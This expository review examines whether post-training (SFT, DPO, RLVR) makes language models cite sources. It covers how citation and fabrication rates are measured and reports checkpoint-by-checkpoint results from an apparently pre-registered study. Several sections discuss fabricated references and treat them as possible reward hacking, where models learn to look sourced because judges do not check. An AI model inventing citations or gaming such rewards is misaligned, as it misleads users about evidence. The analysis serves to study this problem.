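# Source citation in post-trained language models and whether alignment training causes it

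## What citing a source means and how training could produce it

A language model cites a source when it names a work, such as an article, book, court decision or web page, to support a statement. Assistants do this often, sometimes without being asked, and some of the works they name do not exist. The raw models they are built on cite sources much less. Several kinds of training turn a raw model into an assistant, and any of them might account for the change. The easiest way to tell them apart is to follow one ordinary question through all of them.

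### From base model to assistant

A base model, i.e. a language model trained only to continue text, treats an instruction as text to complete, as the researchers' guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. For example, "Why do onions make you cry?" could be the opening line of a children's quiz, in which case a likely next line is "Why is the sky blue?" The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a base model asked to summarise an article would probably continue the article instead.

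According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), base models tend to respond to a question by repeating it, adding more questions, supplying context, or answering it badly. They may also keep writing after they answer. The three base models in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) continued with new questions and answers until they reached the length limit. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) also notes that a bare question gives a base model little indication of whether the text that follows is fact or fiction.

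A base model can still cite sources when the prompt resembles a kind of document that usually has citations. If the onion question looks like the heading of an encyclopaedia article, for example, the continuation may well contain footnotes.

An assistant, by contrast, replies that cutting an onion breaks its cells and releases a gas that irritates the eyes. It may also add a surname, a year, an article title and the name of a journal. The explanation is the same with or without these details, and the question is why the assistant adds them.

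Post-training is all training after the base model. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) made one post-training recipe public in *Tülu 3*, including the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) for assistants built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Their training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. They used 939,344 prompts, kept existing answers that people or leading models had written, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write many of the others. The model learns to end answers like the one about onions with or without a reference, depending on how the example answers end. Because GPT-4o wrote many of the examples, its citing habits can pass into the new model.

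Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes next. Here the training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. For a prompt x with preferred answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂, training pushes up the value of

log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the same quantity for a frozen copy from before the stage, β sets the weight of departures from that copy, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words: the preferred answer should become more likely than it was, relative to the rejected one. The formula has no term for why the judge preferred it. If the preferred onion answer has a reference and the rejected one has none, the reference gains along with the rest of the answer,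 whether or not the work exists.

An older method with the same aim uses a separate reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes three steps. The language model first learns from demonstrations. A second model then learns to score answers from people's comparisons of them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

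The last stage of Tülu 3 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer and sets the reward. The tasks are math problems and instructions a program can test, such as "write exactly three paragraphs". Nothing in this stage looks up references, and none of its programs could mark the onion answer right or wrong.

This recipe has no separate stage for safety training. Lambert and colleagues mixed prompts that a model should refuse, along with harmless prompts that resemble them, into the other data. Together these make up 110,983 of the SFT prompts (about 12%) and about 15% of the prompts listed for DPO. "Alignment" sometimes means everything that turns a base model into an assistant, as in *From Tokens To Agents*, and sometimes only the part concerned with harm. Alignment training in the broad sense could therefore cause citing even if the safety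 data contributed nothing.

Other developers order the stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives the order for Apertus 1.5 as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. OLMo 3 has three separate lines from one base model, and one of them applies reinforcement learning without SFT.

All of this is general post-training. Lambert and colleagues aimed at knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, chat and safety. They did not list citing as a target, though their data may well contain references. Ando and Harada (2026) targeted citing directly in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*. They showed people pairs of Wikipedia sentences, asked which sentence in each pair should carry a citation, and applied DPO to those choices. An experiment of that kind can establish that citing behaviour is trainable,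 but not that ordinary assistants acquired it from general post-training.

### Four properties of a citation

Studies of "citation behaviour" measure at least four things, and a model can do well on one and badly on the next.

The citing rate is the share of answers that contain at least one citation, so measuring it requires deciding what counts as a citation. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) distinguishes six citation styles, including markers directly after a claim, separate reference lists, and narrative citations that work the source into the sentence ("a study in a chemistry journal found..."). Counting only bracketed markers will miss narrative citations.

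A fabricated citation identifies no existing work, but references to real works can also contain errors, so telling them apart requires a rule. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) counts a real article cited with the wrong year or journal as real, because the reader can still find it. A real title paired with another real article's authors counts as fabricated, because no such work exists. Naboulsi records a reference as unverifiable when it can't be classified, for example because a search finds no clear evidence either way.

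A source supports a claim if its content backs that claim. A real article on how to store onions, for example, does not support a claim about onions causing tears. Checking that a source exists does not catch this problem. Naboulsi, for instance, explicitly tells the automated judge to ignore support and determine only which work the reference identifies and whether it is real.

Cite-worthiness is a property of a statement rather than of a source. A statement is cite-worthy if it is the kind that ought to carry a citation. The claim that onion juice treats an eye infection needs one, while theStatement that an onion is a vegetable hardly does. Ando and Harada study this property by asking for a choice between two sentences, which shows which of the two needs a citation more but not how many citations an answer should have in total.

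The share of answers that cite a nonexistent source depends partly on how often the model cites. A model that never cites never fabricates a citation, so this share can rise after a training stage simply because the model has begun to cite, with no change in its accuracy.

### Citing from memory and citing supplied documents

An assistant that cites an article without searching has to reconstruct the surname, the year and the title from memory. Schreieder and colleagues call this parametric attribution, after the parameters in which a model stores what it has learned. In non-parametric attribution, the evidence comes from outside the model. The system may search before or during the answer, or afterwards to find support for what the model has already written, or the user may paste documents into the prompt. Of the 134 papers in Schreieder and colleagues' survey, 126 contain a non-parametric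 approach and only 25 a parametric one (some contain both).

When a model cites one of five supplied documents, the document exists but may not support the claim. When a model cites from memory, the document may not exist at all. In commercial products, the software around the model may run the search and attach the links, so the links under a search assistant's answer are weak evidence of how post-training changed the way the model itself cites sources. Ando and Harada therefore queried closed models through interfaces that run only the model.

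### Four explanations

Post-trained models may cite more because they answer more. A base model that responds to the onion question with another quiz question has no reason to cite anything. On this account, the base model already tends to back up factual answers, having learned to do so from papers and reference works, and post-training only gets it to answer. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* suggests a way to test this, since a few worked examples placed before the question will get a base model to answer without changing its weights. But the base model is also likely to follow the examples in giving or omitting references, so a fair comparison would give the same examples to the post-trained model and test both models with and without references in them.

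The obvious alternative is that the model imitates references in its demonstrations. The format of a reference is arguably much easier to learn than the literature behind it, which would explain why a model produces well-formed references to works that don't exist. Researchers can count the references in open training data such as the Tülu 3 demonstrations, which include 100,000 prompts from conversations between real users and GPT-4, and 10,000 on scientific literature. But if another assistant wrote the demonstrations, imitation doesn't explain why that assistant cites sources.

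A third possibility is that training rewarded answers for looking sourced. Judges who compare two answers can see at a glance that one has references, but checking whether the references are real takes much longer. A judge who skips the check will favour an invented source as readily as a real one. Naboulsi treats this as a candidate case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Preference training could plausibly carry surface habits along with it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared an SFT checkpoint with a DPO checkpoint and found that the DPO checkpoint used bold type roughly six times as often.

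Finally, post-trained models may cite sources simply because they are better at following instructions. Labelers found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more reliably than its predecessor, and "give two sources" is such a constraint. A model that complies but has no way to check its sources will invent them, even if training never rewarded citations. This explanation is weakest when a model cites sources although the prompt neither asks for them nor forbids them. A factual question could be read as an implied request for evidence, but stretching the explanation that far makes it hard to refute.

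All four could be true together, each of part of the change. Taken singly, they predict different things.

| Explanation | Across checkpoints | When the prompt changes | When the training data or reward changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to answer | Citing rises at SFT, but hardly at all among replies that do answer the question | A base model led into answering cites about as often as the assistant | Demonstrations without references still produce the rise |
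| Imitates demonstrations | Citing rises at SFT and stays low in a line of training without SFT | The model cites unasked, mostly on the kinds of question where the demonstrations do | Taking references out of the demonstrations removes the rise |
| Rewarded for looking sourced | Citing rises further at DPO or under a reward model | The model cites unasked, and does so even where no suitable work exists | Balancing references between preferred and rejected answers removes the rise |
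| Obeys requests | Requested citing rises in step with other instruction following, including at RLVR | The gap between base model and assistant is wide when the prompt asks for sources and narrow otherwise | Training on unrelated instructions is enough to raise requested citing |

### Which design could separate them

Comparing how checkpoints from the same base model answer the same questions shows when in training a habit appears, and the method suits any surface habit. *Not X, but When* (2026) applied it to a stock phrase in Mandarin, using the same 1,061 prompts on 12 checkpoints from five model families. All five families had base and SFT checkpoints, but only two had DPO checkpoints, so evidence about the preference stage tends to rest on very few training recipes.

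A more serious limit is that each stage builds on the one before. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers and the reward strengthens some of them, so training cannot strengthen an answer the model never tries. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), when a Qwen3-8B model started with a 0.0% chance of producing a target sequence of words, it never produced the sequence in training and learned nothing. Similarly, references might increase during reinforcement learning only if SFT had already made them likely, in which case neither stage alone would be the cause. This applies less directly to DPO, which learns from existing pairs of answers and generates no new ones, as the engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Training lines that skip a stage, such as the OLMo 3 line without SFT, help separate the stages'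 effects, although they also differ from related lines in their data.

Another approach is to keep the weights fixed and change the prompt. Naboulsi asked each question in four ways: on its own, with a request for at least two academic citations, with a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation, and with a request for at least three substantive paragraphs that doesn't mention sources. The last is a control, because a longer answer has more room for references. This design can show that a request for sources has an effect beyond that of length. It provides little evidence about which training made the model respond to the request, and Naboulsi concedes that it can't distinguish obedience from the effect of reward. Only an experiment that changes the reward could do that.

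Such experiments exist for other habits. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) built one set of SFT and DPO data to induce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and another to reduce it, then ran DPO both from the Llama-3.1-8B base model and from SFT checkpoints. A similar experiment on citing would train one model on demonstrations with references and another on the same demonstrations without them. Each model would then go through two separate DPO runs, one with the original pairs and one with pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers have the same number of references. Differences in citing should come from the demonstrations if models learn to cite by imitation, and from the pairs if the reward explanation is correct.

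Lambert and colleagues have already done part of this experiment for safety training in the narrow sense. They repeated the SFT stage of their 8-billion-parameter model without the safety data and compared the two versions on a dozen benchmark scores, none of which counts citations. Asking both versions the onion question and a few hundred like it would measure how the safety data affects citation at that stage.

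## How citing is measured

To measure how a model cites sources, a researcher has to choose a prompt, find the citations in the reply, look each one up, and judge whether it supports the sentence it is attached to. Each step can change the result, so two studies of the same model may disagree only because they did one step differently.

### The prompt

A test of unprompted citing must use prompts that neither request nor discourage sources. "Give two sources" requests them, and "answer in one word" leaves no room for them. Telling a model that admitting uncertainty is better than citing wrongly doesn't forbid sources, but it discourages them. A developer can also ask for sources in hidden text that precedes the conversation. Naboulsi avoided this by sending each question without any such text.

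Some questions also request a source. The answer to "Which study found the enzyme that makes onions irritating?" is a reference, whereas a model can fully answer "Why do onions make you cry?" without naming any work. Counting the requested reference as unprompted citing would inflate the rate.

Naboulsi's neutral condition gives the model only the question, and he treats any citing under it as unprompted. But some of the questions may themselves request a reference. He describes a third of his 900 questions as asking for citations that exist and are well indexed, and another third as asking for obscure work that exists. Outsiders can't easily count how many request a reference, because he has made only two subsets of 50 questions public, to keep the rest out of future training data. Every checkpoint answered the same questions, so differences between checkpoints are still real, though part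 of a difference could come from better compliance with requests. The level of citing under the neutral prompt is also weak evidence of how often a model cites unasked.

How often a model cites also depends on the subject. His questions come from US case law, scientific literature and medicine, where writers normally cite. A citing rate measured in those fields probably doesn't apply to questions about cooking.

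### Finding the citations

Researchers then extract the citations from the text. One method is to search for fixed patterns, such as a surname followed by a year in brackets. This takes little compute and gives the same results each time, but it tends to miss narrative citations. Naboulsi instead used a language model, which extracted 40,840 citations from 43,200 answers. A language model can recognise a source mentioned only in passing, but its mistakes are harder to trace than those of a fixed pattern.

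A comparison should use the same method to count citations in every answer. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten commercially deployed models and used a stricter filter on answers to prompts that didn't request references. To pass, a string needed at least two of three things: an author and year, the name of a journal or conference, and either a DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) or volume and page numbers. No string in the 3,030 answers passed. But the filter would have missed a source named by only an author and year, as in "Smith (1992) showed that", so the result shows that the models gave no formal references, not that they named no sources.

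### Looking them up

Researchers check whether a cited work exists by searching bibliographic databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and PubMed. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply a reference missing from a biomedical passage. They searched four indexes for every title and manually reviewed possible matches, defined as those with a text similarity of at least 0.90. They counted titles with no match as fabricated.

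But a search can also miss a real reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) ran the reference lists of published papers and preprints through a similar search. Some references had no match even before language models were widely used, usually because of odd formatting or because the databases didn't index the work. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023, and the paper counts only the excess over the earlier level as hallucinated. Researchers studying model answers have no earlier period to subtract, but they could run a few hundred references known to be real through the same search to see how many fail.

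Coverage is worst for material that a database was never meant to hold. Academic indexes don't cover US court decisions, for example, so Naboulsi looked those up in CourtListener, an archive of case law, and recorded any that weren't there as unverifiable.

Even when a search finds the cited paper, studies can differ on whether the reference counts as fabricated. One example is a reference with a real title, the right year and a working DOI, but author names from another real paper. Topaz and colleagues would call it verifiable, because the title and identifier lead to the same paper. Naser's scoring would count it as confirmed, since the title earns 60 points, the year earns 20, and the threshold is 80. Naboulsi's rule would classify it as fabricated. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check references, includes swapped authors among its eleven types of hallucination. It also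 includes a wrong venue, which Naboulsi's rule allows. It notes that existing tools check different things and that publication venues have not yet agreed on a definition.

Errors in author lists are common enough to matter. Among the references that Topaz and colleagues classed as verifiable, the year was right in 95.8% and the author list in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the first author correctly and invented the others.

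### Judging support

To judge support, someone, or some model, has to compare the claim with the text of the source.

Naboulsi's judge, a language model with web search, checked only whether the cited works existed. It re-examined the 31,980 citations that the databases hadn't confirmed, using up to three searches for each, and returned one of three verdicts: real, fabricated or unverifiable. He had planned to report separately how often models cited a real work for a claim it doesn't support. That rate came out as zero, but the judge had no verdict for such cases, so the figure doesn't measure whether the cited works supported the claims.

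Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) distinguish citation correctness, the extent to which a cited document supports the statement, from faithfulness, which concerns whether the model relied on that document. For example, an assistant may write that Berlin is the capital of Germany from what it learned in training, then attach a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, and a reader can check it, but it is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

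### Four rates and their denominators

With a verdict on every citation, a study still has to decide what to divide by. Let N be the number of answers, cᵢ the number of citations in answer i, and fᵢ the number of those that are fabricated. Then:

- citing rate = (number of answers with cᵢ ≥ 1) / N
- citations per answer = Σcᵢ / N
- fabrication per citation = Σfᵢ / Σcᵢ
- fabrication per answer = (number of answers with fᵢ ≥ 1) / N

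In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 100 questions. Model A cites sources in 80 answers, two in each. Of these 160 citations, 32 are fabricated, each in a different answer. Model B cites sources in 20 answers, one in each, and 10 of these citations are fabricated.

| Measure (invented data) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Citing rate | 80% | 20% |
| Citations per answer | 1.6 | 0.2 |
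| Fabrication per citation | 20% | 50% |
| Fabrication per answer | 32% | 10% |

Model B's citations are much less reliable, but users of Model A see fabricated citations about three times as often. Which model is worse depends on whether the report is measuring how far a given citation can be trusted or how often users see a fabricated one.

Real models also change rank depending on whether refusals are counted. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested, at 10.2% of all responses. But it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of responses, and when it did give one, it fabricated it 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated in 13.0% of all responses, so it ranks behind Opus 4.8 when refusals are counted and ahead of it when they are excluded.

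Citations per answer can also change while the citing rate stays almost the same. In Naboulsi's data, pooled over base and post-trained checkpoints, citations per answer rose from 0.87 for the bare question to 1.48 when the prompt asked for at least two, while the share of answers containing a citation went from 67.7% to 66.6%.

Fabrication per answer rises not only with the citing rate but also with the number of citations in each answer. If every citation has the same independent chance p of being fabricated, an answer with k citations contains at least one fabrication with probability

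1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 20%, this gives 20% for one citation, 36% for two and 59% for four. Naboulsi notes that his main outcome is of this kind, so some of any increase he finds could come from models citing more. Reporting all four rates at every stage is therefore the safest way to study what post-training does.

Researchers also have to decide how to count citations they can't verify. Naboulsi excluded the 355 answers that cited only unverifiable sources. He then repeated the analysis with every unverifiable citation counted as fabricated and reached the same conclusions.

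### Citation recall and precision in ALCE

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a common benchmark for measuring whether citations support the statements in an answer. The system being tested gets a question and a large collection of 100-word passages, and has to write an answer that cites passages by number. A separate model, trained to judge whether one text implies another (natural language inference), then checks each statement, normally a single sentence, against the passages.

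A statement's citation recall is 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, imply it. Otherwise it is 0. An answer's citation recall is the average over its statements.

Citation precision gives a citation a score of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't imply the statement on its own and the other passages cited for the statement still imply it. An answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

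As an invented illustration, take this four-sentence answer:

1. "Cutting an onion breaks its cells." It cites passage 1, which says so.
2. "The broken cells release a gas that irritates the eyes." It cites passage 2 (broken cells release a gas), passage 3 (the gas irritates the eyes) and passage 4 (how to store onions).
3. "Chilling the onion reduces the gas, and so does a sharp knife." It cites passage 5, which covers only chilling.
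4. "Tears then wash the irritant away." It cites nothing.

The first two sentences each have a recall of 1 and the last two a recall of 0, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. Of the five citations, passages 1, 2 and 3 each score 1 for precision. The second sentence needs both passages 2 and 3 for support. Passage 4 scores 0 because it adds nothing, and passage 5 scores 0 because its sentence has a recall of 0. Citation precision is therefore 3/5, or 60%.

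The last two sentences show the assumptions behind the scores. The fourth counts against the answer only because it has no citation. Gao and colleagues defend this by noting that nearly all the sentences their systems wrote were informative enough to need one. That may be fair for their question sets, but it means recall can't be used to detect a model that cites where no citation is needed. Passage 5 supports half of its sentence but earns no credit, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method overlooks partial support.

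Citation scores can depend heavily on how the metrics are defined. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same systems with ALCE's metrics and with its own. For one GPT-3.5 system, precision was 39.5% under ALCE's definition and 72.3% under the paper's, while recall was similar (23.7% and 26.1%).

The automatic verdicts agreed with human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. A system can get almost perfect recall and precision by copying the top passage and citing it, so Gao and colleagues also score fluency and correctness.

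ALCE does not measure whether models fabricate sources, because all of its passages are real. It also does not measure whether a model would cite without being told to, because the prompt tells it to cite.

### How far to trust an automated judge

Large studies depend on automated verdicts because checking tens of thousands of citations by hand is impractical. Naboulsi documents the accuracy of his verdicts in unusual detail, and that accuracy was mixed.

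He first labelled 50 citations without seeing the verdicts. The database lookup agreed with his labels on 46% of them, and the lookup plus the judge agreed on 96%. However, 88% of the citations were real, so labelling every citation real would have scored 88%. The difference between 96% and 88% is four citations, which could easily be chance (p = 0.125).

He then labelled 150 more citations, this time from the main study and with more fabrications among them. With the sample weighted to match the full set of citations, the pipeline was right 71.9% of the time, compared with 54.6% for calling every citation real. The 71.9% is well below the earlier 96%, but the two samples come from different models and he labelled the second under a stricter protocol, so the gap doesn't mean the pipeline got worse.

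When the judge overruled the databases and called a citation real, it was right 43 times out of 45. When the final verdict was "fabricated", it was right 48 times out of 60, so about a fifth of those citations were real works. Naser's lookup also mislabeled real works as hallucinated. A language model with web search found that 8 of 75 supposedly hallucinated references were real.

The worst result was for citations the databases had marked as real, which Naboulsi had planned not to re-examine. Only 12 of the 20 he checked were real. He sent 6,852 such citations back to the judge, which labeled 26.8% of them fabricated. This correction raised the share of citing answers with at least one fabricated citation from 50.6% to 56.3%. He reports his main results with and without it.

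The judge's verdicts also shifted during the run. It labeled 36.9% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated, then 49.1% of the next 7,500. In that second stretch, it gave a verdict without looking anything up in 12.9% of cases, up from 1.6%. In the final stretch, it searched as often as it had at first but still labeled 49.8% of citations fabricated. The mix of models, questions and prompts was nearly constant throughout. Even for questions about well-known works, where most citations ought to be real, the share of "real" verdicts fell from 66.2% in the first stretch to 54.9% in the second. So the judge itself most likely changed, but Naboulsi couldn't establish why.

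If the change affected all checkpoints alike, it would probably blur the differences between them without creating any, and Naboulsi found no sign that its effect varied by training stage (p = 0.83). The evidence is less clear for the comparison of prompts. A test based on when the judge reached each verdict found no significant difference (p = 0.12), though the same test had given p = 0.04 partway through. A second test, based on how much the judge had searched, found a difference, mostly in the condition where uncertainty was preferred to a wrong citation. Naboulsi also had the judge recheck 500 citations from the first two stretches, and about one verdict in six changed.

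He made all the hand labels himself. Hiding the verdicts kept him from copying the judge, but without a second labeler there is no way to tell whether someone else would apply his rules the same way. Fabricated legal citations may also be undercounted, because the judge had no access to CourtListener, and a web search can confirm that a case of that name exists without confirming the volume and page.

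I would trust the direction of his comparisons much more than any single percentage. The citing rate depends only on the extraction step, so the judge's drift can't affect it, but these checks don't confirm that it is accurate either.

### What evaluation suites test

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tests that developers run on a model, often at successive checkpoints during training. A suite that recorded unprompted citing at each checkpoint would show directly when the habit appears.

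General tests of factual accuracy don't do this. Naser points out that two widely used ones, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, have no citation component. Test suites that cover citations measure other properties.

Like ALCE, the CiteControl benchmark from *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) tests whether the cited documents support the answer. It gives a model about 20 documents and a question whose answer and supporting documents are already known, so it can score citations without a judge model. Buchmann and Gurevych cite earlier work in which the accuracy of such judges fell to about 50% on complex cases. Knowing the answers also lets them separate bad citations from wrong answers, which no document can support. On a set of questions requiring several steps of reasoning, Qwen3-32B cited 62.5% of the necessary documents overall, but 76.1% when they counted only the questions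 it answered correctly. Both benchmarks instruct the model to cite, so neither measures whether it would cite without being told to.

*HALLMARK* and *CiteAudit* (2026) test whether a tool can find references that don't exist or have inaccurate bibliographic details. HALLMARK has 2,526 entries and compares 13 tools, 12 of which are language models. Test suites like these could help researchers choose a better lookup step, but they don't include models answering ordinary questions.

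An assistant could thus start adding references to half of its everyday answers without changing its score on these four suites. The neutral prompts of Naboulsi and Naser are closer to what is needed, apart from the problems with question wording and the stricter filter. A suitable test would require fairly few resources: it would send a few hundred everyday questions, with nothing added, to every checkpoint and run all the answers through the same extractor. Measuring the citing rate and the number of citations per answer requires no database or judge.

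## Citing before and after each training stage

Naboulsi's study comes closest to such a test. It counts citations at four successive checkpoints in each of three series of open models. Unlike the ideal test, it takes its questions from specialist literature, and three of its four prompts add an instruction to the question.

### Questions, checkpoints and prompts

Naboulsi pre-registered the study by publishing his predictions and statistical methods before he questioned any model. He also fixed the 900 questions beforehand and published a digital fingerprint of the file, so a reviewer who gets the file can check that he didn't change the questions later.

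The questions cover three fields (law, science and medicine) and three kinds of item, with 100 questions for each combination. Known items concern widely cited works, such as Supreme Court decisions or scientific papers with at least 1,000 citations. Obscure items concern real works with only 2 to 49 citations. Unanswerable items have no correct citation. All the real works date from before 2023, so that every model could have seen them in training.

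For the unanswerable items, he had to show that no matching paper exists. He searched four databases for each candidate title and rejected it if any title partly matched or if one of the top results was too close in meaning. The second check caught all 30 near-duplicate pairs he tested. It also rejected three of six pairs of related but different papers, so it tends to discard usable items rather than let bad ones through.

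Two of the series are Tülu 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.1 base models. The third is OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model built on its own base model. Each series has a base, an SFT, a DPO and a final checkpoint. The final Tülu 3 checkpoints come after RLVR, and the final OLMo 2 checkpoint is the released assistant. The Allen Institute for AI post-trained all three series, so the two recipes may have a lot in common, and the three series probably provide less evidence than three independent tests would.

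Each of the twelve checkpoints answered every question under four prompts: the question alone, and the question with a request for at least two academic citations, a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation, or a request for a longer answer. This produced 3,600 answers per checkpoint and 43,200 in total.

He set the models to choose the most likely next word every time. This makes the answers repeatable, but it can exaggerate a change. Suppose training raises the chance that a model cites a source when answering a question about onions from 45% to 55%. A model that always takes the more likely option could then go from never citing on that question to always citing.

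### The citing rate at each stage

| Series | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

In all three series, most of the rise comes at SFT. SFT accounts for 68% of the total rise in Tülu 3 8B, 73% in Tülu 3 70B and 70% in OLMo 2. DPO accounts for 31%, 27% and 30% respectively, and the last stage for less than 1% in each series. With this many answers, the sampling error on each rate is only one or two percentage points, so the increases at SFT and DPO are far too large to be noise. The changes at the last stage are too small to distinguish from zero.

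The 70% figure makes DPO look less important than it may be, because SFT comes first and has more room to raise the rate. Before SFT, Tülu 3 8B gave no citation in 78.7% of its answers. SFT cut that share by about half, to 38.5%, and DPO then cut the remaining share by about half, to 20.2%. In the other two series, SFT cut the share by 59% and 52%, and DPO cut what remained by 52% and 47%.

DPO also accounts for more of the change when the measure is the number of citations. Citations per answer in Tülu 3 8B rose from 0.26 to 0.89 after SFT, 1.37 after DPO and 1.41 at the end. In all three series, DPO contributed between 42% and 47% of the total rise. It made more answers include citations, and it raised the average number in answers that had any from 1.4 after SFT to about 1.7.

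Imitation of demonstrations and preference training therefore both contribute substantially to the habit. Naboulsi remarks that most of the change is already present after SFT. This is true of the citing rate and of fabrication, but about two-fifths of the additional citations appear only after DPO.

### Fabrication at each stage

Naboulsi's main result is about fabricated citations rather than how often models cite. On obscure items, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% at the base stage to 56.7% at the final stage. Without his correction to how citations were judged, the figures are 4.5% and 49.8%. These estimates come from a statistical model that treats the stages as equal steps, so the raw rates show more clearly when the rise happened.

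The table below covers all three kinds of item. The first figure in each cell is the share of answers that contain a fabricated citation. The figure in brackets, calculated from his published counts, is the share among only those answers that cite something.

| Series | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 9.4% (44%) | 35.6% (57%) | 51.1% (63%) | 52.8% (65%) |
| Tülu 3 70B | 9.0% (48%) | 28.5% (42%) | 40.7% (48%) | 40.7% (48%) |
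| OLMo 2 13B | 3.3% (62%) | 34.1% (62%) | 49.4% (64%) | 48.9% (63%) |

From the base to the final checkpoint, fabrication per answer and the citing rate both rose about 4.5-fold in Tülu 3 70B and more than 14-fold in OLMo 2. In these two series, citing answers were about as likely to contain a fabrication at the end as at the start, so nearly all of the increase in fabrication came with the increase in citing. The exception is Tülu 3 8B, whose citing answers became more likely to contain a fabrication, though they also contained more citations and so had more chances to include a fabricated one.

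The bracketed figures are only a rough guide, because a base model may cite on different questions and under different prompts than its post-trained successors, and the OLMo 2 base figure comes from only about 190 answers with citations. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training makes models generally worse at recalling references. The base models invented sources too, but they cited so rarely that few of their answers contained an invented one.

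### The prediction about obscure items

Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on obscure items. He reasoned that a model is unlikely to recall an obscure work and can't recall a source for an unanswerable item, because none exists. If it fabricates only because it can't recall a source, it should behave much the same on both kinds of item. If it fabricates because training rewarded answers for looking sourced, its behavior might differ. An honest answer to an obscure item could still name a work, so he expected the incentive to fabricate to be strongest on those items.

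The prediction failed. Each stage multiplied the odds of fabrication by 1.09 times as much on obscure items as on known ones, but the 95% confidence interval (0.98 to 1.21) includes 1, which would mean no difference. On unanswerable items the odds rose more slowly than on known ones (a factor of 0.70), possibly because fabrication was already common there and had less room to increase.

This null result is weak evidence by itself because the study had limited statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size if it existed. The original plan was to test 23 checkpoints from six model families, with a power of 97.5%. Naboulsi lacked the computing resources for this and tested twelve from three families, which reduced the power to 73%, or 54% at the strictest threshold that his correction for multiple tests could require. He had set 80% as the minimum and noticed the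 shortfall only after he had the result.

He then added three checkpoints from the original plan: Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which shares a base model with Tülu 3 70B, and the base and instruct versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Collecting more data after a disappointing result is risky because a researcher can stop as soon as the result improves. To avoid this, he chose the three checkpoints before generating any of their answers and decided when to stop based on statistical power, not the result. The fifteen checkpoints gave a power of 83%, or 69% at the strictest threshold.

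The predicted concentration in obscure items didn't appear on fifteen checkpoints either. The factor fell to 0.93, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.01, so if the rise is steeper for obscure items, it is steeper by at most about 1% in odds per stage. The estimated share of answers to obscure items that contained a fabrication still rose from 8.1% at base to 44.8% at the final stage.

The failed prediction rules out only a specific version of the reward explanation, in which the model fabricates mostly where a real source exists but is hard to recall. A broader version is still consistent with the results. A judge who prefers answers with references and never checks them will prefer them on every kind of question, including questions about known items. A model trained on such judgments could learn to add references everywhere, which would produce the broad rise that Naboulsi found.

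The citing rates rose by 59 to 71 points in all three series, which is informative even without the high statistical power a null result would need. However, the evidence is limited because it comes from so few series.

### How much of the citing was unprompted

The citation rates for each training stage combine all four prompts, including one that asks for citations and one that discourages doubtful ones. Naboulsi reports citation by checkpoint and by prompt, but not for each prompt at each checkpoint. His totals still limit what those missing figures could be.

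Most of the rise in citation from base to final model would remain if the prompt that requests two citations were left out. The final Tülu 3 8B model cited in 80.3% of its 3,600 answers. Even if it cited in all 900 answers to that prompt, it cited in at least 73.7% of the other 2,700. Its base model cited in 21.3% of answers, so even if none of those citations followed a request, its rate on the other three prompts was at most 28.4%. For Tülu 3 70B, the rate on those three prompts was at least 78.9% for the final model and at most 24.9% for the base model. For OLMo 2, it was at least 68.4% and at most 7.1%, respectively.

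By the same arithmetic, the citation rate without a request must have risen at SFT, but not necessarily at DPO. The whole DPO increase could have come from answers to the prompt that asks for citations. But then the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B would have cited in at most 27% of answers when asked for two citations. That would be surprising, since Lambert and colleagues report that it met the instructions in 72.8% of prompts on IFEval, a test with constraints that a program can check.

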